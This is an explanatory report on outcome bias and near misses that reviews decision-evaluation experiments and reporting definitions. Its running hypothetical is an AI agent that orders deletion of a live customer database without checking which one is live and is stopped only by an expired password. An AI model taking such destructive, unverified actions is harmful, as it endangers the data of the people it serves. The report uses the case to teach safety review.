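# Outcome bias and near misses: telling harm averted by safeguards from harm averted by luck

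## What outcome bias and near misses are, and what "resilient" and "vulnerable" mean

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision or system better or worse because of its result, even when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows. It matters for safety because many dangerous events end without harm, and someone then has to decide how much that proves.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own) to clear old test data from its servers. The agent mistakes the live customer database for a test copy and sends a command to delete it. The server rejects the command because the agent's password expired the night before. Nobody chose that date with the agent in mind, and a day earlier the same command would have erased every customer record. The company has lost nothing when an engineer starts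 writing the incident report.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People often have good reason to look at results, so a definition of outcome bias has to say when doing so is a mistake. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated what only the decision maker knew, what only the later judge knows, and what both know. Only the judge knows the outcome, but it can still be useful evidence. If the judge cannot tell what the decision maker knew, a bad result suggests that the risk looked high at the time. Results from a run of similar cases can also help the judge estimate the odds, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows roughly how many are red.

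Baron and Hershey therefore looked for the bias only in cases where neither excuse applies. The judge knows everything the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, and also learns the outcome. The outcome should then not affect the judge's rating of the decision, and if it does, the judge is biased.

The engineer in the invented case may be in that position. Suppose the log shows the agent's instructions, the names of the databases it could see, and the fact that it never checked which one was live. The server refused the command after the agent had chosen to run it, so the refusal played no part in that choice. An engineer who files the command as a minor error, but would have called it critical if the password had still worked, is showing outcome bias. How much the refusal should change an estimate of how dangerous the whole set-up is is a separate question of probability.

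Hindsight bias is the error of judging an outcome to have been more likely, or easier to foresee, after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how a story ended and asking what odds someone who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who actually didn't know the ending.

Hindsight bias can distort the evaluation of a decision, because people who know the outcome overestimate how likely it was and judge the decision by that estimate. Baron and Hershey were looking for a direct effect of the outcome, one that remains when the judged probability stays fixed, so they told their subjects the odds. In the password case, an engineer who writes that the deletion "was never going to get through" is showing hindsight bias. A colleague might accept that the password would have worked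 on 89 days out of 90 and still judge the agent leniently because the deletion failed, which is outcome bias. Outside the laboratory, the two biases can easily combine.

Baron and Hershey's main suggestion is that people judge decisions by their results, even when they know the odds, because they have learned a rule that usually serves them well and apply it where it doesn't hold. They also suggest that outcomes affect attention. When a patient dies on the operating table, the death makes the risk of surgery stand out as an argument against having operated. By the same logic, a harmless outcome should make that argument less noticeable, so near misses would be a natural place for the bias to appear.

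### What counts as a near miss

In the broadest sense, a near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. Safety staff value reports of near misses partly because they are so common. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), an American report on hospital data, put them at up to 7 to 100 times as frequent as events that harm patients. There is less agreement on whether it matters why no harm occurred.

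Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, reserve the term "near miss" for events that had a real prospect of ending in disaster and, by chance, did not. Two other papers by Dillon and Tinsley define it more loosely. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) requires only that chance "played a role" in averting failure, and *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) refers to harm avoided "largely by chance", as when a bomb fails to detonate. These looser definitions allow for cases where a safeguard also helped prevent the harm. A safeguard is a measure that someone put in place beforehand to stop a hazard from causing harm, such as an access limit, an approval step or a monitor.

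Many reporting systems count both harm averted by safeguards and harm averted by luck as near misses. The Institute of Medicine included any act that could have harmed a patient but did not "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation". A survey of operating-room nurses in China, *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, used a similar definition adapted from the World Health Organization. The European Union's cybersecurity directive, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), covers both events that were "successfully prevented" and events that "did not materialise".

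The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Near Miss Policy Term Definition* also includes both chance and timely intervention as reasons harm was averted. In its example, which shows how easily the two overlap, staff almost operate on the wrong patient after lapses in checking identity, and the error is "caught at the last minute by chance".

A few definitions exclude cases in which only luck prevented harm. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, for example, limits the term to incidents in which a timely safety intervention prevented the harm. Some definitions don't specify what prevented the harm. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) offered "an almost complete progression of events" as one way to define a near miss. In *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) consulted health workers, regulators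 and people from other high-reliability industries and found no clear agreement on what the term covers.

Writers on AI have mostly defined near misses broadly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes an incident in stages. A hazard is a flaw in the system, a situation exposes the flaw to the outside world, and the event that follows either causes harm or is a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not. This definition does not depend on what prevented the harm. A proposal for a public AI near-miss register, on the news site Independent Australia, includes cases where a person, a safeguard or an accident prevents the full harm.

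Legal definitions are often narrower. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the EU AI Act and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, both define incidents by harm that has occurred. The EU's reporting deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days depend on the kind of harm, so no deadline applies to a near miss. California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm, such as deceptive evasion by a model.

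These differences determine which events enter the data. Tinsley and colleagues would count the expired password case as a near miss, but the primary-care classification would exclude its hospital equivalent. If an engineer had instead rejected the deletion at a required approval step, Tinsley and colleagues would exclude the case, and the primary-care classification would include its hospital equivalent. From here on, this report uses "near miss" in the wide sense, except when discussing studies that count only lucky escapes.

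### Two readings of a lucky escape

The terms "resilient" and "vulnerable" come from the same group of researchers and describe how people interpret an escape that was due to luck. People see a resilient near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The system seems to have withstood the hazard, so they feel reassured. They see a vulnerable near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and they take it as a warning.

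Dillon's *Close encounters* describes near misses that have "some plasticity in interpretation", such as when a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide or a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. People can take such an event as proof that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. In the password case, two different notes fit the same log. One engineer writes, "Deletion attempt failed, no data lost, access controls held." Another writes, "Agent ordered deletion of live customer database; password had lapsed hours earlier."

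Whether people see a near miss as resilient or vulnerable depends partly on the information they get. Dillon reports that people tend to think of resilience when there is no visible damage, and of vulnerability when they get details of the harm that nearly followed. In the group's experiments, people who saw a near miss as resilient then took fewer precautions.

People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, cut down from 21 items after a trial with 298 people, that measures how prone someone is to read near misses as vulnerable or resilient. Scores predicted how respondents reacted to a near-disaster scenario. Two reviewers may therefore read the same log differently before either has asked what stopped the command.

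### What actually stopped the harm

That question is about cause, and the answer is the same for every reader. A safeguard stopped the harm if a measure designed to prevent it did so. Chance stopped it if the harm was prevented by something nobody had arranged or could rely on.

Whether a safeguard was "designed for the purpose" depends on the hazard. A company may have sensible security reasons for making passwords expire, such as limiting the use of stolen ones. But nobody meant password expiry to catch an agent deleting the wrong database, and on most days it would not have, so for that hazard the expiry date was luck.

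When someone happens to notice a problem and prevents harm, it is harder to say whether a safeguard or luck was responsible. The Institute of Medicine distinguished a hospital's official barriers, such as double-check procedures, from a "second informal set" of mostly human ones, through which staff spot and correct a developing problem after the official barriers have failed. The Institute counted these unplanned recoveries as a real strength of health care, and an experienced ward can probably expect some of them. But the ward cannot predict which nurse will happen to look at the right chart, and under the definition used here, a catch that nobody arranged is not a safeguard, even if it prevents harm.

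Knowing whether anyone acted also isn't enough to tell a safeguard from luck. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) sorts cyber near misses by whether a human or a system stopped the attack, and by whether the stop was active or passive. Many of the lucky escapes are passive. For example, an employee believes a phishing email but gets busy and forgets to answer it, or malware fails because the victim has not yet installed the software update it was written for. But the passive group also includes an employee who refuses to skip a required second sign-off on a payment, and in that case a safeguard stops the attack.

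Active stops can also be lucky. In 2017 the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the WannaCry ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment, kept contacting an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain, which halted the spread. His action was deliberate and skilled, but the organisations it spared had not arranged it. Other cases involve both safeguards and luck. In the 2016 attempt to steal nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh Bank, a Deutsche Bank employee queried a payment order because "foundation" was misspelled "fandation", which prevented further losses of about $850–870 million. This depended on both the employee's alertness and the thieves' spelling mistake.

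Cause and reading can therefore combine in four ways. The table uses variations on the invented case.

| What stopped the harm | Read as a disaster that did not occur (resilient) | Read as a disaster that almost happened (vulnerable) |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard | An engineer rejects the deletion at a required approval step. The team concludes that the step works and keeps it. | An engineer rejects the deletion at the same step. The team concludes that its controls have failed and scraps the step. |
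| Chance | DANGEROUS: the expired password blocks the deletion. The team concludes that its access controls work and issues a new password. | The expired password blocks the deletion. The team concludes that only timing saved the database and cuts the agent's access before renewing the password. |

Tinsley and colleagues studied lucky escapes, so "resilient" and "vulnerable" strictly apply only to the bottom row. Extending the terms to the top row is useful because people also interpret harm averted by safeguards in both ways.

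The lower left cell is dangerous because the team's response, a fresh password, removes the only thing that blocked the deletion. The next mistaken deletion will go through. Van Steen and colleagues similarly warn that relying on attacks to fail because of downtime or a version mismatch can hide weaknesses and create a false sense of security.

In the upper right cell, people make the opposite error and treat a sound catch as a system failure. The approval step did its job, so a team that scraps it loses a working control. Safety professionals may be more prone than other people to this general kind of over-reading. Sandman (2014), in *Warning, or False Alarm?*, argues that they routinely see near misses as warnings and are prone to a version of the gambler's fallacy in which they think a run of near misses means an accident is "overdue".

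Some alarm is still reasonable after a good catch. The approval step worked, so the team can trust it, but the agent tried to delete the customer database, so the team still has reason to distrust the agent. If the step was also the last barrier, van Steen and colleagues would consider adding others before it.

### "Resilient" as a word for cause

Later writers have blurred the meaning of the terms. Sandman first uses them to label causes, calling a near miss resilient if "you did a good job of preventing the accident" and vulnerable if "dumb luck" prevented it. A sentence later, Sandman calls them ways of seeing, as the original researchers intended. Van Steen and colleagues do not classify near misses as resilient or vulnerable, but they write of events that "reflect luck more than resilience", again treating resilience as a property of the system.

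That is a natural use of the word, but it makes the dangerous cell hard to describe. If "resilient" means that a safeguard worked, then a "resilient near miss" caused by luck is a contradiction. An engineer who writes "resilient" after the password case would also appear to have established a cause when they have only reported an impression. From here on, "resilient" and "vulnerable" therefore describe only how people read a near miss, while "stopped by a safeguard" and "stopped by chance" describe what prevented the harm.

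## What a harmless escape should tell a reviewer

After working out what blocked the deletion in the password case, the engineer still has to decide how much to change their mind. The harmless result can be evidence about the company's defences, and the strength of that evidence depends mostly on what stopped the harm. It doesn't make the agent's decision any better, because the agent had already made it.

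### What the outcome can reveal about the decision

The outcome bears on the quality of the decision only as a clue to what Baron and Hershey call actor information, the things that only the decision maker knew. If the log had lost everything the agent did before the command and the customer records had vanished, the engineer could fairly suspect that the agent had skipped a check. With a complete log, the engineer can look up whether it checked. Baron and Hershey consider judging by results most reasonable when the reviewer has little else to go on, and especially when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. An engineer with good reason to distrust the agent's account of its own steps therefore has some excuse for giving weight to results.

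Even then, a harmful outcome is much stronger evidence of a bad decision than a harmless outcome is of a good one. Baron and Hershey accept that a space-shuttle accident is reasonable first evidence of a bad decision, and they remark that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. But where harm needs several things to go wrong at once, most careless decisions also end harmlessly, so a harmless outcome does little to separate a careful decision from a careless one.

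People can also learn from outcomes when making later decisions. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, an imagined student chooses between two decks of cards and wins $20 if the next card is red. The ordinary deck has 26 red cards and 26 black. Nobody knows the mix in the "mystery deck". After each draw, someone returns the card and reshuffles the deck.

The student learns nothing from drawing a red card from the ordinary deck, since the odds are still even. But a red card from the mystery deck suggests that the deck has more red cards than black, which is a reason to choose it again. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next card is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Winning doesn't make the student's first choice any wiser, although Baron and Hershey's subjects tended to trust a student who won more than one who lost.

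A near miss works the same way. The company has learned that its agent can confuse a live database with a test copy, and it should use that knowledge next time.

### How far the odds should move

An invented example can illustrate how a harmless escape affects confidence in a safeguard. A company has installed a monitor to block dangerous commands and does not know how good it is. A strong monitor would stop 99% of them and a weak one 20%. When either kind fails, harm follows 10% of the time, and in the other 90% something unplanned, such as a lapsed password, prevents it. The reviewer initially considers the two kinds equally likely.

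Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, the strong monitor would miss 10, of which 1 would do harm. The weak monitor would miss 800, of which 80 would do harm. Because the starting odds are even, the reviewer can find the new probability that the monitor is strong by dividing the strong monitor's count for the observed outcome by the total for both monitors.

| What the reviewer learns | Strong monitor, per 1,000 commands | Weak monitor, per 1,000 commands | New probability that the monitor is strong |
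|---|---|---|---|
| No harm occurred, cause unknown | 999 | 920 | 999 / 1,919 = 52% |
| The monitor stopped the command | 990 | 200 | 990 / 1,190 = 83% |
| The monitor failed and chance prevented harm | 9 | 720 | 9 / 729 = 1.2% |
| The monitor failed and harm followed | 1 | 80 | 1 / 81 = 1.2% |

A reviewer who is 50% confident that the monitor is good, and then learns only that no harm occurred, becomes 52% confident. The increase is small because the result is harmless 92% of the time even with a weak monitor, nearly as often as with a good one.

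Evidence from harmless results adds up slowly. Each result multiplies the odds in favour of a strong monitor by 999/920, or about 1.086, so ten independent results multiply them by about 2.28. Odds of 2.28 to 1 are a probability of about 70%. It would take twenty unexplained escapes to match the 83% given by a single event in which the reviewer knows that the monitor acted.

A reviewer who learns that the monitor failed and chance prevented the harm should lower the probability that the monitor is strong to 1.2%, the same as after a disaster. After the monitor misses the command, harm follows 10% of the time whichever kind of monitor it is, so whether harm followed is no evidence about the monitor. A team that would replace its monitor after losing the database has the same reason to replace it after a lucky escape.

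The reviewer can use these beliefs to estimate the chance that the next dangerous command will do harm. Before any event, that chance is about 4%. It hardly changes after an unexplained escape, falls to 1.4% when the safeguard is known to have caught the last command, and rises to 7.9% when the safeguard is known to have failed and luck prevented the harm. A company that records both kinds of event as "no harm" loses nearly all of this information.

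One failure need not show that the monitor is weak if the company also has a record of catches. With three known catches and one failure, the probability that the monitor is strong is 60%. That calculation needs a reliable count of both successes and failures, which reporting systems often lack. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, compared ways of collecting safety data in aviation, nuclear power and health care. Automated surveillance gives more dependable counts but often leaves out why an event happened. Voluntary reports include more about causes, but their number rises and falls with people's incentives to report. A reviewer who wants to do this calculation for real events needs both kinds of data.

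The model also assumes that all dangerous commands are equally hard to catch. If a command is so plainly wrong that even a weak monitor would stop it 95% of the time, catching it raises the probability that the monitor is strong to only 51%. A safety system's chance of failing also generally differs between normal and accident conditions, as *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out. An approver who catches every bad request when few are coming in may do much worse when two hundred arrive at once.

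### When reassurance is rational

A lucky escape is not always bad news overall. The model took the 10% chance of harm as known, but in practice a company may have little idea how dangerous a failure is. In that case, a harmless failure is evidence that failures are less dangerous than people feared.

Suppose the reviewer thinks it equally likely that a missed command does harm 90% of the time or 10% of the time. After one harmless miss, the 10% rate has a 90% probability of being the true one, and the estimated chance that a miss does harm falls from 50% to 18%. The miss still cuts the probability that the monitor is strong to 1.2%. Together, these two changes lower the estimated chance that the next dangerous command does harm from about 20% to about 14%. The company has good reason to believe both that its monitor is bad and that its overall risk is lower than it thought.

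Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, argues that a long series of near misses with global catastrophe should make people doubt how near they were. Suppose a dangerous year leads to a catastrophe either 50% of the time or 5% of the time. Twenty dangerous years in a row without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely if the true figure is 5%.

*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite assumption. It fixes the ratio at one catastrophe for every 100 near misses and estimates about one near miss a year, which implies a risk of roughly 1% a year. With the ratio fixed, every additional near miss raises the estimate. The disagreement is about whether anyone knows the ratio beforehand. An industry with thousands of recorded events and some accidents may have a fair idea of it. For catastrophes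 that have never happened, a figure such as 1 in 100 is an assumption, and there is little evidence to check it against besides the near misses.

Even on Grilo's argument, near misses can still raise the estimated overall risk. The risk in a given year is the chance that the year is dangerous multiplied by the chance that a dangerous year ends in catastrophe. A near miss raises the estimate of the first chance and lowers the estimate of the second. Grilo estimates both with versions of the rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short record. In a 20-year record with no catastrophe, increasing the number of dangerous years from zero to ten lowers the estimated chance that a dangerous year ends in catastrophe from 50% to about 8%. But it also makes dangerous years look much more common, so the estimated overall risk for the next year rises from about 2.3% to 4.2%.

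Engineers divide the problem in much the same way. They call the events and conditions that come before accidents "accident precursors", and these include near misses. A National Academy of Engineering report, which cites Bier and Mosleh (1990) among others, describes how analysts estimate the probability of an accident given a particular precursor and use it to decide which events to investigate first. A near miss can also reveal a type of failure that the risk model left out. The estimated risk should then usually go up, even if the event did no harm, because the old estimate didn't include that hazard. The company in the password case may never have considered that its agent could mistake one database for another.

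People who feel safer after a near miss may be responding rationally, and Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of Bayesian updating as a possible explanation for their findings. Before calling the reassurance a bias, a researcher has to show that it goes further than the evidence justifies.

Reassurance also depends on whether the margin will still be there next time. Suppose the password had worked, but the database software had refused to delete any database with other programs connected. Customers use the live database at all hours, so the same rule would probably block the next mistaken deletion too. The engineer would have found a real margin that the company didn't know it had. The expired password isn't reassuring in this way, because somebody will renew it within the day. A reviewer can't tell the two events apart from a report that records only "deletion failed".

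With so few events to go on, honest reviewers can disagree. An engineer who starts out 99% sure that the monitor is strong will still think there is a 55% chance that it is after one lucky failure, while a colleague who started at 50% will be at 1.2%. Both saw the same event, and neither made an arithmetic error. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes a tension, in how organisations learn from rare events, between agreeing on an interpretation and reaching a correct one. The methods the paper observed guaranteed neither. If everyone leaves a review meeting satisfied that "the controls held", their agreement helps them get on with the work but is weak evidence about the controls.

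### Where safeguards and luck shade into each other

All this assumes that a reviewer can tell a safeguard from luck, and there are serious objections to drawing that line. One is that reliability comes in degrees. In the password case, an expired password would block a mistaken deletion on about one day in 90, while the weak monitor blocks one mistaken deletion in five and the strong monitor blocks 99 in 100. It seems arbitrary to call the expired password luck and the weak monitor a safeguard, since the company is also lucky when the weak monitor catches something.

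The objection is right that a safeguard stopping one incident does not mean we are safe. To predict the next event, a reviewer needs to know how likely whatever prevented the harm is to work again, and being designed for that purpose is only partial evidence that it will. The connection rule in the imagined database was not designed to stop confused AI agents, but it may be more dependable than a badly built monitor.

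Design still matters, because people tend to test and maintain what they put in place on purpose. Nobody intended the connection rule as a safeguard, so an engineer upgrading the database software might remove it without realising that it had ever protected anything. If the team learns about the rule, tests it and decides to keep it to protect the data, it becomes a safeguard from then on, although the first escape was still luck.

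Aviation statistics show how hard it is to sort events by cause. *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC)*, a table of American figures, has a "critical" class for cases in which chance, not a pilot's action, prevented a collision. Another class covers cases in which the aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. These classes come close to separating chance from intervention, but their definitions also rely on distance. A gap of less than 100 feet counts as critical, and the class for pilot action usually requires a gap of less than 500 feet. Distance is easier to estimate than cause, but it can mislead. A pilot who swerves at the last second and misses by 80 feet has prevented the collision, while two aircraft that pass 300 feet apart without either pilot noticing have been lucky. The table also has a class for cases that nobody could settle, and any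 scheme of this kind probably needs one.

A single event can also be a success for one defence and a failure for another. Tamuz describes reports to the American aviation reporting system in which skilled pilots almost lost control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The pilots' skill saved the aircraft, but the spacing rule had failed. The reports did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which took no corrective action until this kind of turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

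When the last of several safeguards stops a harmful action, that is evidence that the earlier ones share a flaw. Suppose a dangerous command must get past two checks before it reaches the monitor, and each check misses 10% of such commands. If the checks fail independently, 1% of dangerous commands reach the monitor, compared with 10% if a shared flaw makes them always fail together. A reviewer who thinks these two possibilities equally likely and then sees a dangerous command reach the monitor should put the probability of a shared flaw at 91%, because a command is ten times as likely to get that far if the flaw exists.

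Whether the catch is good news overall depends on what the company already knew. If it had serious doubts about the monitor, the catch removes some of them. If it already knew that the monitor was strong, it has learned almost nothing new about the monitor, but it has learned that the earlier checks may be weaker than it thought. The estimated share of dangerous commands that reach the monitor rises from 5.5% to 9.2%, and the risk of harm rises in proportion.

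The National Academy of Engineering explains that risk models often assume two failures are independent, and that if precursors involving both occur more often than the model predicts, the assumption is probably wrong. Some organisations set reporting thresholds that count an event as a precursor if one safety system fails completely or two fail partly, whatever the outcome. Such a threshold grades how much of the defence failed, so reviewers don't have to classify every event as "safeguard" or "luck". Without one, extra layers of protection can hide problems. Tamuz cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's work on this effect, which occurs because a later layer stops each early failure before it causes noticeable harm.

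A deeper objection is that "chance" depends on how a reviewer describes the event. An agent might try to delete a live database, only for an access check to reject the command because the agent's password has expired. Three engineers could describe this accurately and still disagree about whether luck was involved. One writes that the check rejected a dangerous command, so a safeguard worked. Another writes that the password happened to have expired when the agent tried the deletion, so the company was lucky. A third writes that a command sent with an expired password was bound to fail, so chance played no part.

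The definition of a near miss has the same weakness. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) calls an event a precursor if it would have led to serious harm had a small set of conditions been "slightly different", and concedes that probably every such accident has a precursor in some sense. Whoever describes the event decides how slight a difference counts. Official categories can be a poor guide, because excluding an event from a category does not make it less dangerous. Tamuz reports that air traffic controllers did not report a near miss over La Guardia Airport, in New York, because it did not meet the technical definition of an operational error.

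This dependence on description can't be removed, but a reviewer can limit it by asking which features of the event will still be present next time. The agent can still confuse the two databases, and the access check will still accept any valid password. The lapsed password will be gone, so a description that relies on it won't fit any future case. The reviewer should therefore use the second engineer's description to estimate the risk of another deletion, because the first engineer's is too broad and the third's is too narrow.

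## Experiments on how outcomes affect judgments of decisions

In experiments since the 1980s, students, online volunteers and experienced doctors have mostly rated the same decision higher when it ended well than when it ended badly. For near misses, it also matters whether a harmless result makes a careless decision look better than it would if the result were unknown, but fewer experiments have tested this.

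### The original experiment and its replication

In the first of five experiments, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases that stated the odds. The students rated the thinking behind each decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

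Each student saw both versions, spaced well apart in the questionnaire. Across the matched cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the success higher in 44.3% of the 140 pairs and the failure higher in 9.3%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understates the effect.

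Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had rated the successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but they had rated the successes between 0.29 and 1.43 points higher.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 online participants, a much larger sample than the original twenty students. They publicly registered their main predictions and analysis plan beforehand. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare the two endings or copy an earlier answer. On average, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

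The researchers also reported the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. It was 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. These figures are hard to compare because the study designs differed. Aiyer and colleagues also required participants to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which they acknowledge may have drawn attention to the outcome. Their result is good evidence that the effect is real, but they tested only one medical scenario, and the size of the effect may differ in others.

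Participants in the replication differed sharply from those in the original study on whether outcomes should count. Only 44 of them, about 6%, said that outcomes should not count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that they definitely should. Those 44 still rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96, which supports Baron and Hershey's finding that people break their own rule. But most of the online participants thought it right to judge a decision by its result, so they were not breaking a rule they held. Reminding a reviewer who shares this view to ignore the outcome may not help much, since the reviewer would first have to be convinced that the outcome is irrelevant.

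Participants also seemed to consider good outcomes more relevant than bad ones. Those who read about a success more strongly supported taking outcomes into account (4.44 out of 5) than those who read about a failure (4.20). They also held the decision maker more responsible for the result (6.01 out of 7, compared with 5.51). This surprised Aiyer and colleagues because earlier research on road accidents had found that people assign more responsibility when the damage is worse.

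### Whether raters are inferring hidden facts

A critic could accept these numbers and still deny that anyone made a mistake. Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier study by Mitchell and Kalb, in which nurses read about a colleague who left a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. A reader who learns of the fall might reasonably suspect that the patient was confused or restless, and that the colleague could have seen this. Similarly, a death after the heart operation might suggest that the man was frailer than the average patient.

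Baron and Hershey's later experiments leave less and less room for such inferences. In the third, 40 people judged choices between simple gambles, such as a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Participants learned that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the man knew nothing more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

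Across four such pairs, winning raised the rating by 9.9 points. In the second experiment, 41 other participants had rated surgical decisions on the same scale, and the gap was only 4 to 5 points. If people were only inferring hidden facts, the gap should have been smaller when a roulette wheel decided the outcome. This comparison counts against the critic, but it is loose because the two sets of cases differ in other ways.

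The fourth experiment used medical cases again, but the physician who chose the operation did not perform it, so a death was not evidence about that physician's surgical skill. Participants rated each decision and also predicted the physician's future competence as a decision maker, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prediction avoided an ambiguity in the ratings, because in everyday speech a "bad decision" can simply mean one that turned out badly.

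Baron and Hershey excluded the competence ratings of participants who thought that outcomes should affect those ratings. The remaining 25 participants still rated physicians 3.4 points more competent after good outcomes. The effect was modest, and the two ratings were equal in 62% of the pairs.

The fifth experiment used the card game with the ordinary deck and the mystery deck. Each of 111 students read about another student who drew from both decks, then said how much they would pay to let that student choose for them in future, or how much they would need to be paid to allow it. Each participant saw only one version.

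In two of the versions, the other student starts with the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one. The first card is a clue to the mystery deck's mix, so switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, and a careful judge should have more trust in the student who loses.

The participants did the reverse. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The others did not change their minds. An inference about hidden facts can hardly explain this result, because the participants had all the facts, and those facts supported the opposite change.

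Baron and Hershey concede that raters may not believe what an experimenter tells them about the decision maker's knowledge, but they would still call the resulting judgment biased unless the rater had good reason for the doubt. Outside the laboratory, people often have good reason to doubt such claims. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that worse outcomes increased blame for accidents mainly because raters thought the person who caused the accident had been more negligent. They discuss hindsight bias and a more rational updating of beliefs as possible explanations.

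For punishment, by contrast, Nobes and colleagues found that people usually assigned heavy penalties only when the person seemed negligent and harm had also occurred. A careless person whose accident does no damage therefore tends to be punished lightly, even if everyone agrees they were careless.

In ordinary life, outcomes probably affect how people judge decisions through both reasonable inference and bias. The gambling and card experiments show that some bias remains even when the outcome gives no information about the quality of the decision.

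### Professionals judging identical care

Hospital case reviewers have training and experience that students lack. The closest test of such reviewers is *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991). The researchers took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The cases covered eight recognised classes of complication, according to a 2011 summary on PSNet, an American patient-safety site.

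The reviewers were 112 practising anaesthesiologists who did not know the purpose of the study. Each saw only one version of a case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. In 15 of the 21 case pairs, reviewers rated the care significantly more harshly when the injury was worse.

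Because the researchers changed the injuries in both directions, real differences in care between severe and mild cases can't explain the result. It is harder than in the roulette experiment to rule out that reviewers inferred facts they weren't given. They relied on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice and weren't told that the injury was invented. A permanent injury might have led them to suspect a longer delay or a slower response than the case described. Caplan and colleagues therefore showed that outcomes strongly affect expert review, but some of the 31 points could be due to inference rather than bias.

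All of their patients were also injured, so the comparison is between harm and worse harm. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, describes a talk by Cheney about a study that comes closer to near misses. Pairs of reviewers independently examined the same insurance claims. Their agreement on whether care was appropriate was fair to good overall but only slight when the injury was temporary, so the verdict depended more on the reviewer when there was less harm.

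A Dutch experiment included cases that ended with no harm. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors to score six cases in which the trainee overlooked a plausible diagnosis. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lung. The case ends either with the antibiotics working or with the patient getting worse because there was a clot.

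The harmless version is a near miss in which chance averted the harm, since the trainee did nothing to rule out the clot and happened to be right. On a ten-point scale, supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The usual pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so luck determined whether the average grade was a pass.

About 97% of the points in the supervisors' written comments concerned the diagnostic process, and few mentioned the result, so the comments would not have revealed this effect. After a bad outcome, supervisors found more to criticise in the same process, with an average of 2.35 negative points against 1.80. Scoring the trainees again after writing the comments made no significant difference. The outcome can therefore affect how severe or lenient a review is, even when the review discusses only the steps taken.

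Outcomes may also affect whether anyone reviews an event. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation, varying the harm to the patient. Participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.73 out of 5 when the patient died and 4.09 when there was little or no harm. The events and their causes were the same, so an investigator could have learned as much from either. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because investigations also help hold people accountable and settle compensation.

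The effect on blame was smaller. Ratings of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 with little or no harm to 3.25 with a death, and ratings of how avoidable the incident was hardly changed. Participants with expertise in patient safety assigned less responsibility to staff overall, but the outcome still affected their judgments. Of these 41 experts, 6 chose at least one punitive recommendation after a low-harm incident and 10 after a death.

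### Whether good results flatter or bad results condemn

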